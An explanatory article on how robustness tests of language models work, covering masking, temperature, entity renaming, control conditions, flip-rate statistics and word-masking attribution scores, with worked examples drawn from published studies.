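# Testing language models with masked words, changed temperature and renamed entities

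## What do the three tests change, and what would count as robust?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. People call a model robust if its answers stay the same when something that should not matter changes. Researchers test this with perturbations, which are controlled changes to the input or the settings.

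Three perturbations are common in this work. Masking hides part of the input. Changing the temperature, a model setting, alters how randomly the model picks each word. Renaming replaces the name of a person, drug or concept with another name for the same thing. All three are called tests of robustness, but they act at different stages of producing an answer, and an unchanged answer is not equally desirable in each.

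### From a question to an answer

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, a small open model, "In what city was J. M. Coetzee born?" The model correctly named Cape Town as the South African novelist's birthplace. Most current models get from a question to an answer in much the same way, which Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe step by step in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

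Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An uncommon name like Coetzee will probably be split into several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers in a network design called the transformer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes into each token's vector some information from the tokens before it, and then a small feed-forward network reworks each vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a large matrix to produce the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

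The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose the only possible tokens were "Cape" with a logit of 5, "Johannesburg" with 3 and "Pretoria" with 1. Their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Cape". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one answer in nine would begin with "Johannesburg". The model then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the calculation for the next one.

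Masking and renaming both change the input text, so they can change everything the model computes from it. Masking may delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. Some versions instead leave the text unchanged and block attention to the word inside the network, which still prevents later computation from using the word.

Temperature acts after the model has computed its logits. The software divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so at a temperature of 2 the probability of "Cape" in the invented example falls from 87% to about 67%. "Cape" is still the most likely token, and the model's logits are exactly the same as before. But once an unlikely draw puts "Johannesburg" into the text, the model computes the next logits from a different input, so they change too. In a long answer, one early draw can affect everything after it.

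### Names, and the things they name

In the renaming test, an entity is a particular person, place, organisation, drug or concept that a text refers to, and a surface form is a string that refers to it. Nishida and colleagues give the example of the footballer Pelé, an entity whose surface forms include "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The canonical name is the form that a reference source treats as standard, and any other form is an alias. Nishida and colleagues use the title of the Wikipedia article as the canonical name. The canonical name depends on the source, since Wikipedia's guidelines favour titles that readers recognise and search for, while a passport office would use Pelé's full name.

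Entity normalisation maps different surface forms to one entity, often to its identifier in a database. Wikipedia does this with redirects, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article about The New York Times. A language model working without outside tools has no such directory, so any link it has between "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" and "Pelé" must come from its training text, and that link may be weak or absent. A model can therefore have memorised a fact but fail to produce it when the question uses another name for the entity. Nishida and colleagues separate memorising a fact from being able to retrieve it through a given name, because most earlier tests used one name per entity and could not distinguish the two.

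They also note that a model may hallucinate when it lacks the knowledge it needs or can't access it. A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Naming Durban as Coetzee's birthplace would be a hallucination because it is false. A summary that adds a detail missing from the document also counts, even if the detail is true. Answering "I don't know" may be unhelpful, but it isn't a hallucination.

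### Which changes should leave the answer alone?

Whether a model's answer should stay the same after a change depends on how the change affects the question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for sensitivity to such changes, treats a change as preserving meaning if it neither alters the right answer nor removes information that the answer requires.

An alias normally meets that criterion because the person and their birthplace are the same under either name. But some substitutions change the question, as when "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" replaces "Pelé" in "What is Pelé's birth name?" and the question then contains its own answer. An alias must also refer to only one entity, so Nishida and colleagues excluded alternative names that matched the label of another entity in their database.

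What counts as a robust response to masking depends on which word is masked. "In city was J. M. Coetzee born?" is still answerable without "what", and Romanou and colleagues count deletions of such common function words as meaning-preserving. If the name is masked instead, as in "In what city was ____ born?", the question has no right answer. The sensible reply is to ask who the question is about, and a model that answers "Cape Town" anyway is guessing or has picked up a hint from elsewhere in the prompt.

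The criterion doesn't apply to temperature, since the question stays the same. If the answer changes when the temperature goes up, that is some evidence of how much more probable one continuation was than the others, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a reworded question.

Even when the criterion clearly holds, large commercial models have not been fully steady. Romanou and colleagues measured the damage from typos, split words, stray spaces and similar noise on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most damaging change of this type on each benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points of accuracy on average and GPT-5 lost 9.3. With paraphrases, Claude lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7. Both models have since had successors, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so these figures probably make some current products look less robust than they are. The smaller loss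 from paraphrases is surprising, because a paraphrase alters far more of the text than a typo does. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have tidied the questions into a form that is easier for models to answer.

### Steady for the wrong reason

All of these are invariance tests, in which the change keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A program that always printed "Cape Town" would pass every one of them. It would fail a sensitivity test, in which the change alters the meaning, so the answer should change too. For example, if a novelist from another city replaced Coetzee in the question, the program would still print "Cape Town", which would be wrong.

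Something similar happened with DynoNet, a dialogue model from before the current generation, which Niu and Bansal (2018) studied in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. Two copies of the model each held a private list and had to chat until they found the one entry that both lists shared. None of the usual rewordings hurt DynoNet's performance, so it looked robust. Niu and Bansal then replaced every word in the conversation except the names of entities with random words. The two copies still completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 94% in normal conversation. The rewordings had not hurt DynoNet because it used only the names.

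An evaluation can report both kinds of test together. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that rate how well a caption fits an image. Its invariance error is the average absolute change in the rating when a paraphrase replaces the caption. Its sensitivity measure is the average drop in the rating when the replacement contradicts the image. A model that gave every caption the same rating would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its sensitivity would also be zero because it couldn't distinguish a correct caption from a contradictory one.

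More recent language models show a milder form of DynoNet's problem. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited the instructions for 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They ran the models' code against the tests for the original exercise, so a model passed if it solved the original problem, even if the edited text no longer described it. In one series of edits, they deleted progressively more of the text. They report that three leading models of mid-2025 still passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt gone. Much of that success came from the function name, which usually describes the task and had not been deleted. When they replaced it with a neutral word, the median pass rate fell to 65%.

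In another series, run on six models, Ismailov and Asanova swapped a word to reverse the task, such as "max" for "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs failed the old tests, and the two researchers read this as the share that had adapted. That share is probably too high, because 8% to 15% of the exercises went unsolved even before they were edited, so some of the 54% must be ordinary mistakes. The deletion figure also doesn't match the methods section, which describes removing a tenth of the *remaining* tokens at each step. Ten such steps would leave about a third of the text, not a tenth. The exercises are also public and well known, so the models may well have seen them in training. These problems don't overturn the main finding that the models often wrote the familiar solution even when it no longer matched the instructions.

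*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between how well models do on a task and how stable they are on it, and concludes that competence at the particular task matters more than the model's architecture or size. If so, invariance failures should become less common as models improve. But the study covers only changes that preserve meaning. The LeetCode exercises suggest that familiarity with a task can also keep a model's answer the same when it should change.

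Training a model only for stability can make it worse at detecting changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using programs that recognise handwritten digits. Engineers harden these programs by training them to keep the same label under any sufficiently small change to the image. Yet changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into what people see as a 5, and a hardened program may still label it a 3. One program was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change below a set size. Tramèr and colleagues made changes below that size that altered the digit itself. The program then agreed with human viewers on 60% of the images edited by an algorithm and 12% of those edited by hand.

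Counting changed pixels is a poor measure of whether a digit has become a different digit, and counting changed words is no better for text. Changing "max" to "min" replaces one short word and reverses the task, while changing "Pelé" to "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" replaces one word with four and still refers to the same man. Whether the meaning is preserved has to be checked by a person or against a database.

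The practice comes from software engineering, where testers have long compared a program's inputs with its outputs without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language software under the name CheckList. Its minimum functionality tests are batches of simple cases with known answers, such as whether "This was a good flight" is positive. Its invariance tests need no answer key because they only compare the outputs before and after a change. When one place name was swapped for another in tweets to airlines, Google's sentiment service of the time failed 20.8% of the cases. Directional expectation tests specify which way the output may move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive, and the same service failed 34.6% of the cases with additions of this sort. A program that gave every tweet the same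 rating would have passed, so a directional test is not always a sensitivity test.

Contrast sets are much harder to pass by giving the same answer every time. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test items that usually changed the right answer. One edit changed two dogs in a caption to three while the picture stayed the same. Under their measure, contrast consistency, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a contrast set correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, in some cases by as much as 25%. Gardner and colleagues cautioned that failing a contrast set shows that a model's boundary between answers is wrong, but passing cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out all the nearby inputs.

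## How is such a test usually built and scored?

These tests begin with a claim about a model that the results could contradict. "The model is robust" is too vague. "The model answers questions about famous people equally well whichever of their names the question uses" is specific enough to test. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose the items, usually questions with known answers.
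3. Generate a changed version of each item.
4. Check that each change does what it should, such as keeping the meaning.
5. Run both versions through the model with the same settings.
6. Score the answers and compare them pair by pair.
7. Compare the result with controls, which are other changes, or no change at all, run in the same way.

The right score depends on the claim being tested. A model can be equally accurate with both names but get different questions right with each, so a researcher who claims that the model gets the same questions right has to count the individual answers that changed.

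### Choosing items and checking the changes

A flip is an answer that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the item changes. Every flip involves one wrong answer, so a model that is 95% accurate on both versions can flip on at most 10% of the items. Easy items are therefore a poor test of stability. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reordered the options in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 41 open models on them. The correlation between accuracy and the share of questions whose answer changed with the order was −0.95. The limit on flips explains only part of this, because the pattern also appeared where accuracy was low enough to allow many flips.

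Checking can eliminate most candidate questions. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about facts on which published sources disagree. They wrote each question in two forms. One names the subject, such as Mother Teresa, and the other identifies the subject through clues, such as her founding of the Missionaries of Charity. Both forms have the same answers, so a difference in score measures the effect of identifying the subject indirectly. A language model checked that the source documents supported the answers, and a second one searched the web for independent evidence. Human reviewers then rejected questions that referred to the wrong entity or gave away the answer. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,094 of the 8,254 candidates.

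Rewrites produced by a language model need checking too. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) studied routers, programs that decide which of several language models should answer a question. To see whether a reworded question would still go to the same model, they had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, rewrite questions at five levels. The examples below are for the question "How to reduce the pain of a sore throat with a natural substance?"

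| Level | What the instructions allow | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Character | Typos, swapped letters, look-alike symbols | "wth a natural subtsance" |
| 2. Word | Synonyms, misspellings, dropped minor words | "Alleviate pain from a sore throat using a natural remedy" |
| 3. Syntax | A different sentence structure | "How can I use a natural substance to reduce the pain of a sore?" |
| 4. Paraphrase | A different voice, style or tone | "What are some natural remedies I can use to soothe a sore throat?" |
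| 5. Rambling | Irrelevant text before or after the question | "The sky is blue today", then the original question |

The syntax rewrite omits the word "throat", so it is about a different complaint. A router might be right to send it to another model, but that would count as a failure. Huot and colleagues describe removing duplicate rewrites but don't mention checking their meaning.

They rank the levels by how far each is supposed to move from the original meaning. However, a router that itself ran on a language model kept about 60% of questions with the same model at every level, so the level number is a poor measure of how strong a change is. Other generators also use the same labels for different edits. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a set share of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, while Gemini's "word-level" rewrite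 above changes most of the sentence. Two papers can therefore both report robustness to synonyms even if the changes they tested aren't comparable.

### What each control rules out

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. The difference between the two rates had a p-value of 0.27, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 27% of the time if gender made no extra difference. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0%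 after the rewording. That gap is small but less likely to be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.038.

The simplest control is to run the unchanged item again to check whether the answers would have changed anyway. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measures whether a model's choices change when a computer processes inputs in batches instead of one at a time. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices. Running the inputs one at a time again changed none, so the 62 changes came from batching.

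Commercial models often give less repeatable answers, even at temperature zero. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models the same multiple-choice questions twice, and then again with the options in a different order. GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 21.0% after reordering, so the second figure alone would overstate the effect of order. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%, so there was no sign that order mattered. In other cases, changing the presentation clearly has a larger effect than rerunning the same test. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave matching answers to 96.4% of repeated ordering problems, but to only 87.9% when the presentation changed.

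When the model answers in free text, a researcher can sample many responses to each version and convert them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how far the responses have shifted and to test whether the shift exceeds the model's ordinary variation.

The researcher needs to compare the change with a harmless edit of about the same length, because a rerun can't show whether any edit would have had the same effect. Yang and colleagues used both checks on 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about care. They altered the patient's gender or writing style in four ways and tested two Llama models, which gave 24 comparisons. The alteration changed the answers more than repeated sampling did in 14 of these, but more than a paraphrase did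 in only 2 of the 14. The other 12 could still include real effects that were too small to detect with so few patients.

The control paraphrase has to change as much text as the tested edit because longer edits cause more flips. On one of the care questions, the flip rate rose from 6% when a paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when it changed 60%. Matching is easy for a gender swap, which may alter a single word, but harder for a heavy rewrite. When the target was more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of it. The rest changed too little, so the control caused too few flips and the tested change looked more damaging than it was. Paraphrases can also alter the meaning by accident, which makes the tested change look less damaging than it was.

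The controls and the main test also have to use the same scale. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had three models turn 150 requests into commands for software tools. They reran the requests at temperature zero and also tried four harmless edits, such as adding a line that told the model to use the tools. They report that the edits caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as the reruns. But they measured reruns by the standard deviation of the average score over 150 requests, and edits by the standard deviation for a single request, which would be about 12 times larger even if edits and reruns caused equal variation. On a common scale, their tables imply that two differently edited versions disagreed on about 1% to 3% of requests, and two reruns on about 0.1% to 1.3%. For the larger of the two Llama models, both figures were about 1%. The edits did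 matter for the other two models, but much less than the published ratios suggest.

An edit that changes the meaning shows whether the test can detect a change at all. Yang and colleagues repeated the gender swap but asked "Is this patient male?", so the answer should have changed. It did in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one. A much lower figure would have suggested that the model's answers didn't depend on the text or that the scoring was broken. They also checked for false alarms by making the patient one year older and asking the same question. The answers changed no more often than after a paraphrase.

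The last control is to repeat the edit at increasing strengths, such as hiding 5%, 20% and then 50% of the words. A real effect usually grows as the change gets larger, so this helps rule out a chance result from one particular edit. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore reports a separate flip rate for each strength, which also allows two kinds of edit to be compared at equal strength.

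### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, first with the canonical name and then with an alias:

| | Right with alias | Wrong with alias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with canonical name | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Wrong with canonical name | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The accuracy change is the difference between the two totals, here a fall from 70% to 68%. The flip rate is much higher, at 16% of the questions, because 90 answers became wrong and 70 became right, for a total of 160 flips. Most of these flips cancelled out, so accuracy changed little.

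Papers define flips in different ways. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which measures the effects of compressing a model, counts changes between right and wrong, as in this example. Yang and colleagues count any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another. If half of the 230 questions that were wrong both times had received two different wrong answers, the flip rate under that definition would be 27.5%. Either count can also include scoring errors if the grader marks a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently.

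Another measure is consistency, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. In the example, 610 of 700 did, or 87%. This measure suits a claim about keeping known facts, but it leaves out the 70 answers that went from wrong to right. Selecting initially correct answers also favours lucky ones, so consistency would probably be below 100% even if the researcher asked the same questions again.

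Worst-case measures use several variants of each item and count the item as a failure if the model fails on any of them. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes a version of this, the share of items whose answer changes under at least one of up to ten types of rewrite. Worst-case measures are useful if a user might phrase a question in any of those ways, but the result depends heavily on the number of variants. If each of five variants independently made 10% of originally correct answers wrong, 41% of those answers would be wrong on at least one variant.

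A test that uses eight variants of a question needs eight reruns of the original question as a fair control. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) makes this comparison for Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options. Over eight identical requests, Jev gave the same wrong answer every time to about 38% of the questions. A stability score would count all of those as successes, so it needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

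### Is the difference more than chance?

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. It ignores the questions that were right both times or wrong both times, because they don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the alias made no difference to accuracy, the 160 flips should split about evenly, like 160 tosses of a fair coin. The test squares the difference between the two kinds of flip and divides by their total:

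(90 − 70)² / (90 + 70) = 400 / 160 = 2.5

The p-value, from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, is about 0.11, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The fall in accuracy is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The two names may still differ in how well they work, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

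The same fall of 2 points can be significant if fewer answers flip. If 30 answers had become wrong and 10 had become right, the result would be 400 / 40 = 10 and the p-value would be below 0.002. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a researcher reports only the two accuracy figures.

Suppose the researcher also asks every question a second time with the canonical name, and 10% of the answers flip. Much of the 16% would then have happened without any change of name. The alias adds about 6 points, though subtraction is only approximate because a random flip can undo one that the alias caused. Consistency needs the same correction. If the rerun flips are split evenly between correct answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become correct, 650 of the 700 correct answers would stay correct on the rerun, so the alias's 87% should be compared with 93%, not 100%.

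A gap of 6 points is still more than chance would normally produce with 1,000 questions. The alias probably affects which questions the model gets right, but it is unclear whether it lowers overall accuracy or whether the name itself is the cause. If rewording another part of the question by the same number of tokens also flipped 16% of the answers, that would suggest the model is sensitive to wording in general. If the plain rerun had already flipped 16%, there would be no evidence that the alias had any effect.

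### Several answers to the same question

Researchers often sample several answers to each question, because a single answer depends partly on chance. But ten answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of ten questions. If the model doesn't know where Coetzee was born, most of its ten answers will probably be wrong, and they don't show what it knows about other people.

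Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Let n be the number of questions, k the number of answers to each and μ the average chance of a correct answer. Some questions are harder than others, and σ is the standard deviation of that chance across questions. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

(μ − μ² − σ²) / nk + σ² / n

The left-hand term comes from the randomness of individual answers and shrinks as k grows. The right-hand term comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

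For example, a test might have 100 questions with ten answers each, an average accuracy of 70% and a σ of 0.4. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, but the formula gives 4.1. Collecting unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to 4.0, while asking 1,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.4.

Repeated answers can also make McNemar's test misleading. Counting every result in the alias example ten times would give 900 flips to wrong and 700 to right. The statistic would rise from 2.5 to 25 and the p-value would fall below one in a million, although the copies contain no new information. Counting real repeated answers as separate questions causes the same kind of error, even though they are not exact copies.

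One remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. In the example, a computer would draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would include all the answers to each drawn question, with the canonical name, with the alias and from the reruns, and recalculate the difference of interest, such as the alias flip rate minus the rerun flip rate. It would repeat the draw and calculation at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results would give a confidence interval. Yang and colleagues resample whole prompts in this way and use the same draw for the tested change and its control.

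The same reasoning can apply to groups of questions. If a test has five questions about Pelé, a model that doesn't recognise his full name may get all five wrong. It is then safer to resample by person, keeping each person's questions together.

### Measuring changes in text and probabilities

Right-or-wrong scores don't work for open-ended text, such as the continuation of a story. A common alternative is normalised edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one output into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing aligned. It measures how much the text changed, not whether the meaning did. For example, "Cape Town" and "Cape Town, South Africa" are the same answer, but their distance counted in characters is 14 / 23, or 0.61. The distance between the years "1940" and "1941" is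 only 0.25.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares probabilities instead of finished text. If P(i) is the probability of token i after the original input and Q(i) is its probability after the changed input, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of

P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the earlier invented example, the probabilities of "Cape", "Johannesburg" and "Pretoria" were about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an alias changed them to 60%, 30% and 10%, the KL divergence would be about 0.18 with natural logarithms. "Cape" would still be the most likely token, so greedy decoding would choose it both times and the change would not count toward the flip rate.

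Yang and colleagues found such a shift when they had the open model Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender raised the flip rate by only 0.7 points more than a paraphrase did. But the model's probabilities shifted consistently away from "professor" when the biography became a woman's. They used a separate regression to estimate the direction of the shift, which KL divergence alone does not show.

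Researchers need the model's probabilities to calculate KL divergence, and many commercial services don't provide them. KL divergence is also less reliable for comparing results across different texts or models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 802 combinations of model, text and compression. Among pairs of combinations with clearly different flip rates, the one with the lower divergence had more flips in 0.2% of cases when the original model and text were the same, 8.1% across different texts and 10.8% across different models.

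Chan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of measure can matter. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia, damaged 5%, 30% or 50% of each in six ways, and compared what small models wrote next. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, replacing 5% of the characters at random gave a normalised edit distance of 0.54, while replacing 5% of the tokens gave 0.18. But replacing characters damages more of the text, since changing 5% of them alters about 23% of five-letter words.

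At 30%, random tokens and random words changed the output by almost the same amount, with edit distances of 0.58 and 0.57. But random tokens raised the negative log-likelihood, which measures how hard the text is for the model to predict, to 8.6, compared with 7.4 for random words. When the share of damaged characters rose from 30% to 50%, the edit distance went up but the negative log-likelihood went down. An earlier blog post by one of the researchers, emilyzfliu's *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, also reports KL divergence for the smallest GPT-2. The divergence jumped when the first 5% of characters were damaged and then changed gradually, but it rose steadily as more tokens were replaced.

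Chan and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors. Damaged characters and typos changed GPT-2's vectors the most, but this is hard to interpret because such edits can split words into different tokens, so the compared vectors may no longer belong to the same word. Their best-controlled test compared replacement tokens that an algorithm picked to be especially damaging with random tokens in the same positions. At 30% replacement, the chosen tokens gave GPT-2 a negative log-likelihood of 11.0, against 8.5 for the random ones, and an edit distance of 0.64, against 0.57. The number and position of the edits were the same, so the extra damage must have come from the algorithm's choice of tokens.

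## What does hiding words reveal about what a model uses?

If a model's answer depends on a word, hiding that word should change the answer or at least make it less probable. Researchers use this idea to find the parts of a prompt that a model relies on. But hiding a word doesn't only remove information. It also leaves a gap, a placeholder or a different sentence, and the model responds to that too.

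### Four ways to hide a word

Suppose a model has to decide whether a short film review, "A dull, tedious film", is positive or negative. A tester could hide "dull" in four ways:

| Method | What the model receives | Difficulty for a model that never saw masks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A special token in place of "dull" | The token has no learned meaning |
| Deletion | "A tedious film" | Later words change position, and the grammar often breaks |
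| Neutral placeholder | "A ____, tedious film" | The characters are familiar but may look like a blank to fill in |
| Blocked attention | The full text, with attention to "dull" switched off | Training never produced this pattern of attention |

The mask token comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers train BERT-style models by hiding about 15% of the tokens in a text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. The model therefore learns that the mask token stands for a missing word. Most chatbots run on models that learn only to predict the next token, so they don't learn this meaning from their training.

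*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and asserts that this avoids the side effects of unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that next-token models never learn to treat anything as an absence of information, so padding tokens and vectors of zeros are unfamiliar to them too. The second view is more convincing, because nothing in next-token training would teach a model what a mask token is for.

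Deletion only requires editing the prompt, so it works on any commercial model. The remaining text may read naturally but can have a different meaning, as when deleting "not" from "not dull" reverses the review. A placeholder at least shows where text was removed. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, replaces the most influential tokens with whitespace.

Blocking attention leaves every word in place but requires access to the model's internals. Information can also leak around the block. If the tester stops only the last position from attending to "dull", the word's meaning can still reach that position through the vectors of "tedious" and "film". *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used this method on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model multiplied four-digit numbers more accurately when meaningless filler, such as digits of pi, came before the answer. Blocking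 attention from the filler to the worked examples in the prompt changed accuracy by no more than one or two points. The model could still attend to the examples directly when producing the answer, so this result doesn't show that the examples were useless.

### Scoring a hidden word

The usual score for a single token is called leave-one-out. For token i, it is

log p(answer | full input) − log p(answer | input without token i)

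A positive score means that hiding the token made the answer less probable. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies this formula to whole passages of a document. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the probabilities themselves, which can give a different ranking. With natural logarithms, a fall from 80% to 40% and one from 2% to 1% both score 0.69, but the differences in probability are 40 percentage points and 1 percentage point.

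Two related measures score a group of words, known as a rationale, that supposedly explains the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for such explanations, defined them as follows:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the answer's probability falls when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the model sees only the rationale. A good rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues also scored words picked at random. On film reviews, the words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates importance from many altered copies of a text, scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency. Random words scored 0.06 and 0.33.

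Leave-one-out can go badly wrong when two words carry the same clue. Here are some invented probabilities for the film review:

| Input | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| "A dull, tedious film" | 0.98 |
| "A tedious film" | 0.97 |
| "A dull film" | 0.97 |
| "A film" | 0.50 |

The leave-one-out score for "dull" is log(0.98 / 0.97), or about 0.01, and "tedious" gets the same score. Both words appear useless, although the model has no other basis for its answer. Hiding both gives a score of 0.67. A sufficiency test would also show that the words matter, since the model would probably answer "negative" if given only "dull".

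Testing every pair of words quickly takes a lot of computation, since a 500-token prompt has 124,750 pairs. A tool called ContextCite instead hides random selections of the text and fits a simple model that estimates how much each part contributed to the output.

Real documents often state the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) covered facts in page images with grey boxes. For 41% to 56% of the items, hiding one copy of a fact made the fact look unnecessary, but hiding every copy changed the answer. The model's memory can act as another copy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing a passage could show where a claim came from when a model answered a question given documents. The score was the chance of ranking a random pair of claims correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51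 on the one model reported.

Cheng and colleagues trained a tool to predict leave-one-out scores from a model's attention. The tool found the evidence that human annotators had marked more reliably than leave-one-out did. The two were about equal when hiding one part of the document could change the prediction a lot. Leave-one-out did worse when evidence appeared twice or when the model could answer without the document. In the second case, leave-one-out may be right. If the model answered from memory, the document played no part, even though a person would mark a sentence in it as evidence.

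A high score can also mislead. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. Hiding words may therefore assign most of the importance to the question, even if the informative text is elsewhere.

### Lost information or strange input?

The main objection to all these scores is that text with hidden words is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the text the model learned from. Accuracy may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

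Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, showed that the problem is real. They tested RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, after fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task). When they masked every word, only the length of the text was left, so the sensible output was the most common label every time. The ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, which missing information alone can't explain. RoBERTa's original training included masks, but only on a small share of tokens, and Madsen and colleagues think fine-tuning probably erased what it had learned about them.

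An earlier remedy was to hide the supposedly important words throughout the training data and retrain the model. Madsen and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the test then measures a different model from the one in use. They propose three steps instead.

The first is masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each training batch intact. In the other half, it masks a random share of each example's tokens, drawn separately for each example from 0% to 100%. Across 16 classification datasets, the models did about as well on ordinary text as before. With every word masked, they now did about as well as always giving the most common label.

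A statistical test then checks whether the masked test examples are still familiar to the model by comparing its internal vectors for them with its vectors for other masked text. The examples consistently passed after masked fine-tuning, except in a few datasets at 100% masking, but often failed after ordinary fine-tuning. Passing does not prove that the examples are familiar, since it only means the test found no difference.

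The last step is to compare the explanation with random masking. The tester masks the words that the explanation ranks highest, a tenth of the text at a time, and recalculates the ranking after each round to find redundant clues. The explanation counts as faithful only if accuracy falls further than it does when the tester masks the same number of random words. Madsen and colleagues scored explanations by the area between the two accuracy curves. On sentences from film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6 and a common gradient-based method scored 12.2. Another gradient-based method scored −3.7, which means that masking its highest-ranked words reduced accuracy less overall than masking random words.

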